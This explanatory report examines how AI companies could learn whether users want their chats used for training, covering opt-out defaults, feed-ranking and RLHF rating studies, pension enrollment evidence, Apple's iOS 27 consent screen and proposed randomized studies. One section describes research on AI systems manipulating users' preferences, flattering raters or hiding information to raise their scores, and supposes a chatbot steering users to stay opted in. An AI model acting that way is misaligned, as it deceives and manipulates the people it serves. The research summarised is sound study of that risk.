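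### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the main test of this idea on a real platform. Twitter ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, but users could opt out and see the latest posts from accounts they followed instead.

In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked about each post, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

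The ranked feed contained more anger than the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). People liked its posts slightly more overall (by 0.06) but liked its political posts less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site.

Twitter's ranked feed matched what users wanted slightly better than the chronological feed did overall, but worse on politics. Counting how many users kept the ranked feed would not reveal that difference, because the setting applied to the whole feed.

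Relying on what people say they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by people's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer posts from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about twenty posts isn't much like scrolling through them.

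### Systems that can change what people want

The party guest's considered preferences stay the same all evening. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead ask what happens when an AI system can change the preferences that determine its score.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores it at +100 each time. If the system simply adds up Bob's scores as they come in, three rounds are enough to make it worthwhile:

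−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The later Bob is pleased with the result, while the earlier Bob would have been horrified. The system's designers have to decide whose opinion counts, and each answer leads to a different problem:

| How the designers score the system | What the best-scoring system does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| By what Bob wants at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | It gains by making Bob easier to please |
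| By what Bob wants at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | His earlier objection counts for nothing |
| By what Bob wanted at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he started as one | He can't change his mind |
| By whether every version of Bob prefers the result to no action | Does nothing | It may be too cautious to help anyone |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring methods in all and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. They consider the standard way of training chatbots from human feedback closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot could therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

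A system that plans less far ahead has fewer of these incentives, because the benefits of changing somebody's mind would come too late to affect its choices. But a system that planned only one step ahead would still choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

These are toy examples with made-up scores, so they aren't evidence that any real chatbot is changing what its users want. But they do show that satisfaction afterward isn't enough to justify an influence. If users say they're happy with training after a year of having it on by default, they may just have got used to it, or they may have learned from experience that it does them no harm, much as some of the Afghan savers seem to have learned that they could afford to save.

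Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing the effects of a system's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That comparison is harder for a training setting, because the setting has to start either on or off unless the company makes users choose.

### Changing how people rate AI behavior

Developers also design the screens on which people rate AI systems. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied whether they could change people's ratings without changing what those people valued.

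The participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants could reasonably judge the clips in more than one way. Suppose one vehicle collects a coin while heading away from the goal, and another moves straight toward the goal without collecting anything. The first has more points at the end of the clip, but the second has made better decisions.

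A system that learns from these ratings has to assume which standard people are using. If it assumes that they are counting points when they are judging decisions, it may learn the wrong values. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use the standard that the system assumed:

- They showed people the relevant score for each clip.
- They trained people to judge clips by that standard.
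- They changed only the question that people answered.

The first two methods brought people's ratings close to either standard. Changing the question also helped, but the effect was clear only for some standards in some settings. In a follow-up, people who had to apply the training to a new task didn't follow one of the standards at all, perhaps because they were tired.

In these experiments, the design made the ratings more useful. The points for a coin or the goal never changed, and the system could learn them more accurately if people answered the question it was built to interpret. So an interface can change people's answers without misleading them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on other research to argue that ratings are more like survey answers than direct observations of a stable preference. A developer that treats them as direct observations will mistake some effects of its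 own wording for people's preferences.

### How similar is a training toggle?

Opt-out toggles are most comparable to feeds and ratings as ways of measuring what users want. In all three, the company chooses what people see, records what they do, and can use the record to choose what they see next. The same record can also mean different things. A user who views nine items in a session may enjoy it or regret it, and a 5% opt-out rate may result from a good explanation or a hidden button.

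The comparison between scrolling and leaving a toggle alone works less well for psychology. People who keep scrolling do too much on impulse, whereas people who leave a toggle alone do nothing, often because they don't know it exists. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, unhappy users eventually quit, which at least gives the platform a sign that something is wrong, but users who have never heard of the training have no reason to quit over it.

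Unlike chatbot users, raters know they are being asked a question and have to answer it, though the interface can affect how they interpret it. The researchers in the vehicle experiments also knew the correct answers, because they knew how many points everything was worth. A company doesn't already know its users' views on training, and the theorem on values and rationality rules out deriving them from behavior alone.

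A toggle also has far less power to change people's values than the system in Bob's story, because it shows everyone the same few words and can't adapt to their replies. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for keeping people opted in, the chatbot might learn to give each user who asked about leaving training on whatever answer was most likely to keep them opted in. That would be much closer to Bob's situation. None of these studies found a company doing this, but a developer that wanted to avoid it would have to keep the opt-out rate out of the chatbot's reward.

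The two cases also differ in how a mistake affects the company. A social media company that fills its feed with posts people regret viewing may eventually lose those users. An AI company that mistakes users' unawareness for approval gets more data, so it has less reason to look for the error.

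## How could a developer find out what users want?

A developer could learn much more by randomly giving new users different defaults, making some answer a direct question, and later asking everyone whether they have the setting they want. Each group would need only a few thousand users, a small number for a large chatbot company. The answers would still depend partly on how the company worded its questions.

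### A study with three starting positions

Suppose a chatbot company randomly assigns new adult users to one of three groups:

- Training starts on, and the user can switch it off.
- Training starts off, and the user can switch it on.
- The user has to answer yes or no before the first chat, with two buttons of the same size and color in random order.

All three groups see the same short description of training. In the two default groups, it appears in a notice that also shows the current setting and that people can close. The switch controls only training, so nobody has a reason to change it to hide their chat history.

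A week later, the company asks a random tenth of users whether it is training on their chats, what that involves, whether they can stop it, and whether they think the switch works. It doesn't ask the other users, because asking about the setting would also remind them that it exists.

After a month, the company sends a plain reminder to a third of each default group, a reminder that includes the switch to another third, and nothing to the rest. After three months, the company tells everyone their current setting and asks if it's the one they want. People can answer yes, no or "I don't mind", and anyone who says no can change the setting on the same screen.

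| Comparison | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers after a week | People who understood the setting from people who didn't know about it or had false beliefs |
| Plain reminder against no reminder | Not noticing or forgetting, from other reasons for inaction |
| Reminder with the switch against plain reminder | Effort, from other reasons for inaction |
| Final answer against current setting | What people say they prefer, from what they did |
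| Required question against both defaults | What people choose when they can't do nothing |

Some people will say yes to the final question just because it's easier to agree. To measure this, the company could ask half of the respondents "Do you want training on or off?" without mentioning the current setting.

The two default groups supply the numbers for Goldin and Reck's formula, which covers only consistent choosers. The required question adds evidence about everyone else. Suppose 5% of users switch training off when it starts on, 8% switch it on when it starts off, and 40% say yes when they have to answer. Then 87% of users follow the default. If consistent choosers give the same answer to the required question, the followers must account for the other 32 points of the 40% who said yes:

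share of default followers who say yes when asked = 32 ÷ 87 ≈ 37%

In this invented case, a company with a 5% opt-out rate asks users whether it may train on their data, and 60% refuse. Asking could also show that most users agree.

To protect the people in the study, the company could keep all their chats out of training until the final question, and then continue to exclude the chats of anyone who said no.

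### How many users would it take?

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference *d* between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to one in 20 when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Shares near 50% need the most people, so for a five-point difference the worst case is:

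7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group

Three groups would need about 4,700 people in total, or 6,300 if the company used a stricter significance threshold to account for three comparisons. Distinguishing an opt-out rate of 5% from one of 10% takes only about 430 people per group. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

The company would have to send the follow-up question to more users, because many people ignore surveys. If one in five replied, it would need to ask about 7,800 people in each group to get 1,570 answers. A bigger sample wouldn't correct the bias if the people who replied had different views from those who didn't, so the company could also require a few hundred randomly chosen users to answer before their next chat.

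### When employees had to choose

The best evidence on active choice in a real workplace comes from a pension plan. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had required new employees to choose, though not as an experiment. Until late 1997, new full-time staff had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The company didn't penalize those who ignored it, but the form came in a packet with legally required paperwork, and only 5% failed to return it. The company then moved enrollment to a phone line, so anyone who wanted to join had to call.

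After three months, 69% of employees hired under the old system had joined, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more of those who had to call signed up. They took 30 months to reach the level the other group had reached in three. Evidently, many of those who hadn't joined early on were not refusing to join. An opt-in rate for AI training measured soon after launch could understate support in the same way.

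This wasn't a randomized trial, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time, such as allowing loans. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made joining more attractive and hid part of the effect. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of replacing paper with a phone line. Under the old system, employees expected that if they turned down the plan, they would have to wait until January for another chance, which may have hurried some of them into joining. But if that were the whole explanation, the two groups should have matched after a year, and they didn't.

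Carroll and colleagues argue that because most employees joined when they had to choose, companies that enroll people automatically aren't mainly "tricking" them into saving. An AI company could defend an opt-out design the same way if most of its users said yes to a direct question. But it couldn't assume they would, because the employer in the study added at least 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to a limit, and users get no such obvious reward for sharing their chats.

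The same paper supports testing two kinds of reminder. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who replied joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. Only 123 people replied, so the comparison is rough, but thinking about the plan didn't lead many of them to join. Other employers offered a simpler way to join, such as a postcard with the contribution rate and investments already filled in, which raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

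### The costs of asking everyone

If a required question takes 15 seconds to answer, asking 100 million users takes about 417,000 hours of their time in total. At $20 an hour, that is about 8 cents' worth of time per user, spent once. This is a small amount for one service, but it would add up if every app did the same.

Hurried answers are a more serious problem than lost time. Carroll and colleagues found little sign of them at the financial company. Employees who had to choose were no more likely to drop out of the plan later than those who had chosen in their own time, and their contribution rates varied less after adjusting for characteristics such as pay and age. The lower variation suggests that the deadline hadn't made the choices more haphazard, though it could also mean that people who took longer made better use of what they knew about their own finances. But these employees had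 a month to decide about their own pay, while someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may give the question two seconds.

Carroll and colleagues also concluded that active choice works better than a default when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate. A default works better when most people want the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more about the decision than they do.

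Users seem to differ, since about a third of those in the German survey about Meta wanted the training or didn't care. Many users also know little about how training works, which would favor a default if the company chose it purely for their benefit. The economists' model assumes a planner who chooses that way, but an AI company that wants the data has its own interest in the choice.

### Apple's "Not Now"

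Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, with a new version of its assistant called Siri AI. When people turn it on, a setup screen asks them to help improve Siri and Apple's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. The two options are "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now", according to Miller (2026) in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. This design is opt-in because Apple collects the recordings and text only if the person agrees, but Apple asks everyone who turns on the assistant.

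Apple previously asked people whether they wanted to help improve Siri and Dictation. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a passage by Miller, who says that the company collects the same type of data as before but now also trains its foundation models on it. iMagazine's *iOS 27 pyta ponownie o zgodę na udostępnianie danych* (2026) reports that Apple asks even people who agreed to the earlier request. Asking them again is good practice, because someone who agreed to help Siri recognize their accent hadn't agreed to train a general model.

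The screen favors sharing, however. MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* points out that the share button is a prominent blue, while the refuse button below it is gray. In the cookie experiment, color and order had small effects, so this probably matters less than the wording. The heading presents sharing as a way to help, and the screen gives no equally prominent reason to refuse. "Not Now" covers both people who never want to share and people who are busy, and MacTechNews takes the label as a hint that the system will ask again. If Apple kept asking, and a tenth of the remaining people agreed each time, 41% would be sharing after five requests, even though 90% had declined the first.

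Pressing "Not Now" doesn't stop all use of a person's data either. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, the company stores search requests made through Siri and uses them to improve Siri and Search. People can turn this off with a separate switch, "Help Apple Improve Search", which is on by default. Apple also keeps some information about each request, such as its category and whether it succeeded, and may use it to fine-tune Siri and other models. The company doesn't link these records to a person's Apple account, but someone who pressed "Not Now" could easily think they had refused more than they had.

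Neither this page nor the launch-day reports by Miller and MacTechNews give the share of people who agreed. If Apple published that figure, it would come from people who had at least seen the question. But it would cover only those who wanted Siri AI and could get it, and they may be more enthusiastic about AI than other iPhone owners.

If many people who agreed to Apple's old request now choose "Not Now", the new purpose may have put them off. But some people would decline any request the second time, so to check, Apple would have to show the old request again to a random group of those who had agreed to it.

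### More detailed questions

A developer could ask users separately about kinds of data, purposes and storage periods, instead of offering a single switch for everything. The answers would show which conditions matter to people, and might let the developer collect data from users who would refuse a blanket request.

A small chatbot study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues gives a reason not to ask users overly detailed questions. Students in the study could use a panel to disguise personal details in their messages, and most treated different kinds of information differently. One student removed social security numbers at once, and another thought street addresses weren't very private. The panel also let students treat each name or address separately, but they all applied one choice to every item of the same kind in a message.

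Four kinds of data, three purposes and three storage periods make 36 combinations, which is too many to ask each user about. For research, a company could show each person a few combinations at random and estimate the average effect of each condition on people's answers. The actual setting could then offer only the two or three distinctions that mattered most.

Detailed questions still frame the choice, because the company decides which options to list. If it offers storage periods of one, three and five years, one year looks short, but it would look long beside a week and a month. In the Facebook data experiment, the range of prices shown affected answers more than the default did.

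More switches can also make refusing harder. Tsai quotes a forum user who complained that iOS 27 makes people turn off Apple's AI features individually, whereas iOS 26 had one switch for all of them. Knodel and colleagues list granularity among the things to get right when asking for consent, but they also think some uses shouldn't depend on a checkbox. They argue that training shared models on encrypted messages is incompatible with the encryption.

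### One setting for many services

A phone or browser could ask users once whether AI developers may train on their data, then pass the answer to every AI service. Estimates for cookie banners suggest that this would save the most interruptions, and people might think harder about one important decision than about twenty small ones. A shared setting would also record objections to services that offer no opt-out.

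The maker of the phone or browser would then choose the wording and the default. The default could look like the users' own choice, just as one platform's template made thousands of Czech online shop owners appear to refuse training. Requiring users to answer would reduce that problem, but the wording would still influence them. A single answer also can't show that someone trusts a university but not Meta, unless the setting allows exceptions. Like robots.txt, the setting works only if companies honor it.

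### Asking an informed sample

Governments sometimes bring randomly chosen citizens together to study an issue and then vote on it. An AI developer could do the same with 200 users, paying them to spend a weekend questioning engineers, privacy advocates and people who had opted out. The group could vote at the beginning and end of the weekend, and a similar group that received no information could vote at the same times.

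This method would show what users think once they understand the question, which neither an opt-out rate nor a quick survey can do. Participants could also propose conditions that the company hadn't thought of, such as deleting the data after a year. Some people have no settled view of AI training, and this method would give them a chance to form one.

It would also be easy to bias, because whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing can influence the vote. An outside body should do both, with critics of the company involved. People who give up a weekend to discuss data policy may differ from other users, and 200 votes have a margin of error of about seven points. By the end, the participants know far more than ordinary users. Their vote is good evidence about which policy users would favor if informed, but they can't give consent for anyone else.

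### The case for keeping training on by default

Better models benefit everyone who uses them, including people who share nothing. Suppose a model trained on everyone's chats is worth $5 a year to each user, and each user values the privacy lost by sharing at $1. If everyone shared, each user would be $4 better off. But one person's chats barely improve the model, so each person who shares loses $1 worth of privacy and gains almost nothing from their own contribution. Under an opt-in design, people might leave training off while hoping that others switch it on. An opt-out design avoids this problem because most people keep the default setting.

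The argument is stronger when the benefit is safety, since a model that responds badly to a suicidal user can harm someone who had no say in how the company trained it. Real conversations can also reveal mistakes that the developer's own tests miss.

An opt-out design also tends to collect more representative data, and a model trained mainly on volunteers' chats could serve other people worse. Finally, an opt-out design doesn't interrupt anyone. If a proper study found that most informed users would say yes, making everyone answer would waste their time, and a default of "on" with a clear notice would be reasonable.

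### The case against

The $5 and $1 are averages at best. Somebody who has told a chatbot about an abusive partner may lose far more than $1 by sharing their data, and an opt-out design protects them only if they find the switch. The company also shares in the gains and chooses the default, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the benefit to users outweighs their loss of privacy.

Developers have other ways to get data. In July 2026, Apple still said that it didn't train its foundation models on users' interactions, and that its sources included public, licensed and synthetic data and data from dedicated studies. But by September it was asking for those interactions, which suggests it expected them to help. A developer that wants varied conversations could pay a representative group of users for them. Nor does a company need to train on users' chats by default for safety reasons,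 because it can make a narrower exception for dangerous conversations, as Anthropic does with chats it flags for safety review.

People may also be more willing to share their data than supporters of opt-out designs assume. In the Swiss experiment, 92% donated a conversation for no personal reward. A developer that users trust that much can ask for permission and lose little data. If most users would refuse, the extra data from an opt-out design comes largely from people who would have said no.

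Turning training on for users who object is also harder to reverse than leaving it off for users who would have shared. Users who want to share can switch it on later, at which point the developer has lost a few months of chats, but users who object can't remove their words from a finished model. This is a good reason for a developer that doesn't know what its users want to ask them or leave training off. The best reply to this argument would be a well-run study showing that most users agree to training, and companies with millions of new users could run such a study within months.

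### What to publish beside an opt-out rate

A developer that publishes an opt-out rate should also publish:

- the date, the number of eligible users, and whether the rate counts accounts, active users or people who saw a notice
- pictures of the notice and settings screens, with the default and the number of clicks needed to change it
- the share of a random sample of users who knew their current setting and understood it
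- anything else that users lose or change by opting out, such as chat history
- the data that the company still trains on after someone opts out
- the number of people who used temporary chats or closed their accounts during the same period
- the other versions of the screen that it tested, with the opt-out rate for each
- the results for randomly chosen users who started with training off or had to answer, with margins of error
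- separate rates by country, age group and length of time on the service, where the groups are large enough to protect privacy

A company could report most of this in a short statement. Using the invented results from earlier in this section, it might write: "On March 1, 5% of our 40 million monthly adult users had training switched off. In a random sample, 31% knew that training was on. Of 2,100 new users who had to choose, 40% said yes. Of 2,100 who started with training off, 8% switched it on within three months."
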